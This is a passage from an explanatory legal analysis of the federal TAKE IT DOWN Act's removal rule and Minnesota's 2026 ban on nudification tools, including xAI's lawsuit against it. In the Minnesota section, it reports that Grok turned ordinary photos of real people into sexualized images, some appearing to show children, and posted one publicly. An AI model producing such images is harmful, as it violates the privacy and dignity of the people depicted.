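A platform is immune from claims over removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful, but it risks a penalty if it keeps the image. If its lawyers see a 1% chance that keeping a reported image will lead to a single penalty of $53,088, the expected cost of keeping it is about $531. Removing it costs next to nothing because, as CDT's Becca Branum said on the podcast, a single post "doesn't really make a platform all that much money."

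Checking the request also costs money, $5 if a moderator paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes on it. A company that cared only about its costs would remove the image without checking, unless it thought the chance of a penalty was below about one in 10,000. EFF predicts that platforms will rely on automated filters, which often flag lawful material. Franks worries that a "torrent of bad faith complaints" will crowd out the real ones, making the rule counterproductive for victims.

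The Act's immunity covers only removals based on "facts or circumstances" that make the unlawful publication apparent, so a platform that removes everything on request might not qualify. But this is a weak safeguard, because Section 230 and the platform's own terms of service already protect it from most suits over removals.

A better reply is that the 1% figure cannot apply to every request. A platform that refuses to remove a picture of a fully clothed senator runs almost no risk, because the rule does not cover the picture. The pressure to remove is strongest when the image is plainly a nude and the platform cannot tell whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Someone has to bear the risk of a mistake in those cases, and Cruz and Klobuchar put it on the person who posted the image. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Unanimously Passes Cruz-Klobuchar Bill Stopping AI 'Revenge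 Porn'* describes the duty as removal within 48 hours of notice from a victim. Putting the risk on the person who posted the image is defensible for private nudes but harder to defend for the prisoner photograph, where the platform has the same incentive to remove and the public has more to lose.

### The comparison with copyright law

Congress had a model for a removal system in the DMCA, but left out its protections against misuse.

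| | Copyright notice | Removal rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline | Prompt, with no fixed number of hours | 48 hours |
| False requests | Liability for knowing misrepresentation | No penalty in the Act |
| Poster's answer | A counter-notice, after which the image returns unless the claimant sues | None in the Act |
| Service that refuses | May lose its protection from a copyright suit | Risks an FTC penalty |

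The removal rule requires only a statement of good-faith belief, while someone who sends a copyright notice under the DMCA must also state, under penalty of perjury, that they are authorized to act for the owner. *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), notes that both CCRI and the libertarian Cato Institute consider the rule worse than the DMCA in this respect. The DMCA itself has a poor reputation, and CDT's letter described it as "routinely abused to silence constitutionally protected information and criticism."

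There is a good reason not to copy the DMCA's counter-notice procedure. Once the poster objects, the service generally puts the material back within 14 business days unless the claimant sues. An abusive ex-boyfriend could use this to force his victim to choose between going to federal court and seeing the image return. Conner also pointed out that formal requirements can discourage people from reporting images that already embarrass them.

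These arguments do not justify leaving out a penalty for deliberate lies. Congress could have punished people who knowingly file false requests without lengthening the form for honest victims. It could also have required platforms to tell the poster about the removal and consider an appeal while the image stayed down. The Act does not stop platforms from doing this voluntarily or from restoring an image they removed by mistake.

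### Encrypted services

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipients can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot search for a reported image or its copies. CDT's letter called a duty to remove such content "an impossible obligation," and the Internet Society, in an open letter, called the Act "an existential threat to encryption." Both groups fear that companies will weaken encryption or scan pictures on users' devices to avoid penalties. EFF adds that victims rely on encrypted services to store evidence and talk to advocates. Before the House vote, EFF reported that members of the House committee had proposed amendments to clarify the provisions at issue, but the committee's leaders had rejected them all.

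The text gives these companies two defenses. The rule covers only images "published on the covered platform," and a picture sent privately to one person may not count as published, for the same reason that it may fall outside the crime. The Act also penalizes only a failure to "reasonably comply," and failing to remove something a company cannot see hardly seems unreasonable. But Congress listed "messages" as user-generated content, and a large encrypted group looks more like a forum than a private letter. A company deciding whether to offer encryption would want a clearer answer, which Congress could have provided by exempting encrypted messaging as it exempted email.

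### Selective enforcement

In his March 2025 address to Congress, Trump said he looked forward to signing the bill and added that he planned to use it on his own behalf, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online." EFF took the remark seriously and asked what website would resist a request from an official who could start an investigation.

Trump may have been joking, and most of what people post about him is not an intimate image. Neither he nor the FTC can use the rule to order the removal of ordinary criticism. The more realistic concern is which platforms the FTC chooses to pursue. Trump had fired the agency's Democratic commissioners, and Conner said on the podcast that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, no longer treated it as independent. Franks doubted that X had much to fear while Musk, its owner, was close to Trump. She also questioned why Congress had extended the FTC's authority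 to nonprofits for this rule, since she could not think of a nonprofit among the worst distributors.

A supporter could reply that without this extension, a site could escape the rule by organizing as a nonprofit. The FTC also needs a court to impose a penalty, so a judge would see the evidence before a platform had to pay. That protects a company willing to go to court, but a small site may give in when threatened with an investigation. And a court cannot make the FTC bring a case against a company it prefers to leave alone.

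### The record since May 2026

The FTC said on 19 May 2026 that Ferguson had written the previous week to 15 companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. X's inclusion is mild evidence against Franks's fear, though sending a reminder takes the FTC little effort. The agency also opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them.

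The large platforms had mostly prepared. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes three checks of 16 apps and platforms between 12 and 19 May. By the deadline, Indicator had found some way to report synthetic images on every platform except Apple's. It did not test whether the companies acted on reports within 48 hours.

On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. It did not name them. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026), the agency alleged that the sites gave people no way to request removal. The FTC gave the recipients 48 hours to contact it about their plans to comply, but made no formal finding that they had broken the law.

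The removal rule is poorly suited to sites that make fakes. If a site gives a fake only to the user who ordered it, it may not have published anything, and the woman in the picture is unlikely to know there is anything to report. The rule works much better for a site that displays its users' creations in a public gallery. Both kinds of site can add a removal form and continue making fakes.

No FTC lawsuit or fine under the removal rule is publicly known as of early December 2026. The anti-pornography group NCOSE says emphatically that the Act is being enforced (*Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum*), but the domain seizures it celebrates came under the criminal provisions. In October the FTC (2026) sued a company that sold help to victims of sextortion, or blackmail with intimate images, over allegedly false promises to customers, not over a platform's failure to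 remove anything. The agency was still inviting complaints in September (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), but no complaint totals appear to be public.

No court challenge to the removal rule is known either, although Franks had expected technology groups to seek an injunction soon after the signing. Many state laws regulating platforms have drawn such suits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media*. xAI, the company behind Grok, has also challenged a state law under the First Amendment. The large platforms may be reluctant to challenge a rule they publicly supported. The first test in court could come when the FTC sues a platform and the platform raises the First Amendment and Section 230 in its defense.

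No documented case of someone using the Act to remove lawful speech has become widely known, but that is weak evidence that the critics were wrong. Congress did not require platforms to publish removal figures, so on the day the rule took effect, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged them to publish the figures voluntarily. EFF has promised to watch for wrongful removals, but they will be hard to find because a platform does not have to tell the person who posted an image that anyone asked for its removal. A wrongful takedown under the Act can therefore look like ordinary moderation.

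## State laws, from Missouri's failed bill to Minnesota's ban on tools

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no clause displacing state law, so someone who publishes a sexual deepfake can face state charges or a lawsuit as well as federal charges. Ballotpedia, which tracks state legislation, counted 47 states with some kind of deepfake law by mid-2025. That total includes laws about election deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse, so fewer states probably protected adults from sexual deepfakes.

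### The ordinary state law

Most of these laws punish the person who makes or spreads the image, let the victim sue, or do both. California gave victims a right to sue in 2019 and added a criminal penalty in 2024. In Virginia, prosecutors must prove that the defendant spread the image maliciously, intending to coerce, harass or intimidate. Texas requires no such intent, and its law covers producing a fake as well as distributing one, so a person could be guilty there without showing the fake to anyone.

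Michigan's Protection from Intimate Deep Fakes Act, which Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed in August 2025, is a typical recent example. Creating or distributing a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent is a misdemeanor, punishable by up to a year in jail and a $3,000 fine. It becomes a felony, with up to three years and a $5,000 fine, in more serious cases, such as when the offender wants to make money or to harass or extort the victim. The victim can also sue.

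Missouri lawmakers introduced HB 2573, which they called the Taylor Swift Act, in 2024. It would have let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue whoever disclosed them and made disclosure a crime. The bill failed, and lawmakers revived the idea in 2026 as SB 1117 and HB 1887. Missouri did not enact the Taylor Swift Act in February 2026, although some websites say it did. The bill's main contribution would have been the right to sue, because Congress has since made publication a federal crime but has not passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would create a federal right to sue.

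Tennessee's ELVIS Act of March 2024 protects people, particularly musicians, from unauthorized commercial imitation of their voice and likeness. It often appears in lists of deepfake laws, although it addresses a different problem.

### Why Minnesota turned to tools

Minnesota already had a law against sharing sexual deepfakes when Molly Kelley learned that a family friend had made them of her and other women. The law was little use to her because she could not show that he had shared them. "The harm here is at creation," she said in FOX 9's *Musk vs. Minnesota on nudification law*.

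Kelley and two of the other women, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, testified before a state House committee on 19 February 2026. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) summarizes their testimony. The man had taken a family photo of Guistolise from her private Facebook account. Kelley was six months pregnant when she found out, and she stopped going to work because she did not know where the images were. Hurley missed two months of work and went into debt while she tried to recover and helped find and warn the other women.

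By then Grok had made the subject far more prominent. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users asked Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs. According to court filings described by KQED, one South Carolina woman posted a picture of herself fully clothed on 2 January and discovered the next day that Grok had turned it into a sexual image and posted it publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of some of the victims, alleges that xAI first responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers.

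A lawyer for RAINN, an organization that opposes sexual violence, gave the Grok estimates to Minnesota legislators in March. The estimates cover sexualized images, a wider category than nudes, which helps explain why the legislature did not limit its ban to nudity.

The text of the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 1119* (2025), posted in March 2025, already proposed a ban on nudification technology, so the idea did not come from Grok. But Grok probably changed the politics. The House passed its version, HF 1606, by 132 votes to 1 and the Senate by 65 to 0, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026). Governor Tim Walz signed it on 7 May 2026, and the law took effect on 1 August. Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at the operators of nudification tools, but MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification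 Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes Minnesota as the first state to ban the technology outright.

### What the law bans

The law, published by the Minnesota Legislature as *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users access, download or use the service to "nudify" an image or video, and must not nudify one for a user. Nobody may advertise or promote a service that does this. A user who requests a fake does not break this law but may break others.

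Minnesota's law defines nudifying an image as altering or generating it so that it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that an original image did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. The definition of an intimate part comes from the state's sexual assault laws and includes the groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast as well as the genitals. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini could therefore violate Minnesota's law, though it is usually outside the federal crime.

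The reference to an original image leaves a possible gap because the wording allows two readings. If a user types a celebrity's name without uploading a photograph, as people may have done to make the Swift images, a company could argue that there was no original. The state could answer that the legislature wrote "altered or generated," and that any clothed photograph of the celebrity counts as the original.

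The legislature exempted services that require "technical skill," which it defined as substantial skill and judgment by a human creator in controlling the output. This protects conventional photo editors, in which making a convincing fake takes skill. It is less clear whether the exemption covers an editor that can also generate a body from a typed request.

The law has no exception for consent, and it applies whether or not anyone shares the image. The state does not have to show that the owner knew what a user was doing. These choices make the law easier to enforce than the federal crime, and xAI has attacked them more heavily than the rest of the law.

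The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of the tool. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* misreads this as a fine each time someone views a deepfake, so that one viral image could ruin a company. Even without counting views, the maximum penalty for generating 100,000 images would be $50 billion. At the rate RAINN's lawyer reported, 190 a minute, Grok produced that many sexualized images worldwide in under nine hours. But many of them would have had no connection to Minnesota, and a judge would be very unlikely to impose the maximum for each.

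The person depicted can sue for up to three times her actual damages, including mental anguish, as well as punitive damages, legal costs and a court order. Unlike the DEFIANCE Act, the law offers no flat sum, so she has to prove her losses. But she can sue without finding the man who typed the request, and a company like xAI can pay a judgment that a classmate or an ex-boyfriend could not. The right to sue may be worth very little if the operator is anonymous and abroad.

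### xAI's objections

xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, sued Attorney General Keith Ellison on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without their consent. Its complaint is that the law is overbroad.

Much of the argument concerns the definition of an intimate part. xAI says the law would cover shirtless men and people in swimwear, and it offered the court a picture of Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and former New Jersey governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The company also objects that the law has no exception for images with political, artistic, scientific or medical value. According to Fortune (2026), it adds that the law covers images the person depicted consented to, even those she made of herself. In that last case, the company that let her make the image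 might face penalties, but she would not. The title of Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) might lead readers to expect otherwise.

xAI's other main objection is that a company can be liable even if it forbids nudification, blocks most attempts and bans the users responsible. The law has no safe harbor for good-faith efforts. No filter for AI-generated images is perfect, so a company that wants to avoid all risk has to block many lawful requests too, or stop editing pictures of people. This is much the same incentive that critics see in the federal removal rule, with a maximum penalty more than nine times as high.

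xAI says Minnesota could have relied on narrower laws, including its own deepfake statute and the TAKE IT DOWN Act. At the August hearing, its lawyers said the state should have used the definitions in those laws and added an exception for parody, FOX 9 reported. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) is critical of Musk and nudification apps, but it too argues that the law is not narrowly tailored.

xAI has apparently not relied on Section 230. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists the First Amendment as its only legal theory. The Minnesota law leaves Section 230 as it is, so the company could try the defense later, but it would have to persuade a court that an image Grok generated was really the user's content. Minnesota may have made that easier. To show that Grok is a mere tool, its brief quotes *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, a 2019 decision in which a website won because of Section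 230. The more firmly the state insists that users create the images, the more xAI looks like a service hosting other people's content.

### The state's answers

Ellison first responds that xAI has no speech of its own at stake. His office argues that Grok makes pictures on request, and that a law about what a tool can do regulates conduct. It compares nudification with software for breaking the locks on copyrighted films, which a federal appeals court likened in 2024 to lock picks for burgling a bookstore. The state also argues that xAI cannot assert its users' rights, because it bans them from making these images and has sued some who did.

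The state concludes from this that the law deserves only intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve a substantial government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. This is the weakest part of the brief, because Minnesota allows software that adds a hat to a photograph but bans software that exposes a breast, and the only way to tell them apart is to look at the picture. Courts usually treat a law that depends on what an image shows as a content restriction and apply strict scrutiny.

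On swimwear, the state answers that the law protects a person's choice about how to appear. A photograph of a competitive swimmer in a swimsuit is legal because the swimmer chose to wear it, whereas a fully clothed man whom software puts in the same swimsuit made no such choice. This account of the harm is coherent and fits the Grok images well, but it works less well for a shirtless governor, whose bare chest few people would regard as a violation. The state suggests that the federal court could ask Minnesota's Supreme Court what "intimate part" means, which might lead to a narrower reading.

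The state gives two answers on satire that are hard to reconcile. It says the law exempts parody entirely, because nobody would believe that a parody showed the person's real body. It also says that someone who wants a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman can make one in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if parody were fully exempt. A photorealistic image can be obvious satire overall and still leave viewers thinking that the chest is the politician's own, and it is unclear whether the law exempts such an image.

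Ellison's office responds to the objection about consent by arguing that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can get the same result by taking one, so she loses only the use of a dangerous tool. This is true of most selfies, but it does little to help people who want an image that a camera cannot take.

The state argues more convincingly that laws against publication are not enough. They help only after someone has found the image, and RAINN told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who targeted them. The state's brief also cites xAI's report that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests, all while the narrower laws were in force. But a ban limited to images of children, or to nudity without consent, would address the same abuse, so the figures do not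 justify the law's full breadth.

They may still be enough to defeat this lawsuit. xAI is asking the court to reject the whole law before anyone has enforced it. To succeed, it has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The state points out that xAI can count its suspensions and reports but has given no comparable figure for the lawful images that the ban would prevent. A few examples about governors and sumo wrestlers will not prove that the unconstitutional applications are substantial. If xAI loses on this ground, a company could still challenge the law later over a particular image.

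### The rulings so far

xAI asked for an emergency order on 29 July, and Judge Donovan Frank refused it two days later. In his *Order* (2026), he noted that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested that the harm was not immediate. The state later contrasted this with its new ban on prediction markets, which was scheduled to take effect on the same day. Opponents of that ban had sued early enough for a judge to hear full arguments first.

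The Justice Department then filed a statement supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's law, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The statement compared the law with federal laws against the same kind of harm, according to Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI’s Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026). The administration had earlier campaigned for one of those federal laws, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but opposed Minnesota's attempt to go further.

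On 4 September, Frank refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked enforcement during the lawsuit. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, in a passage quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also found that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State." *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him as calling the ban on tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the new technology. Frank did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the constitutional issues "deserve, and will receive, full consideration" when he rules on the state's motion to dismiss.

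xAI had meanwhile changed its product. It told the court that it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, and that its moderation of their image-editing requests had risen by more than 10%, as Ticong (2026), in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*, reports. Both sides can use this. It shows that a large company can comply without withdrawing its image tools, which undercuts the claim of irreparable harm. But some of the extra requests that Grok refused may have been lawful, and xAI has not said how many. Smaller operators may have taken less notice of the law. FOX 9 reported around the time of the August hearing that some apps were still making explicit images.

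xAI appealed on the day of the ruling, and on 2 October the federal appeals court for the region, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold while the case continues. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) and CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* both report the decision, for which the court gave no reasons. Judges deciding whether to grant this kind of relief normally consider how likely the challenger is to win, so the order is modestly good news for xAI. It is also somewhat surprising. Earlier in 2026 the same court had upheld the refusal of an injunction in *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, and Frank had cited the trial court's ruling in that case when he faulted xAI for its delay. Without reasons, nobody outside the court can tell whether the judges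 disagreed with him about the delay or doubted the law itself.

The scope of the pause is unclear. Press reports describe the whole law as on hold, but xAI had asked Frank only to stop enforcement against xAI itself, and the only defendant is the attorney general. The law may still bind other companies, and a woman whose picture someone nudified after 1 August might still try to sue in a Minnesota court. As of early December 2026, no later ruling in the case is publicly known, and no court has decided whether a state can ban these tools.
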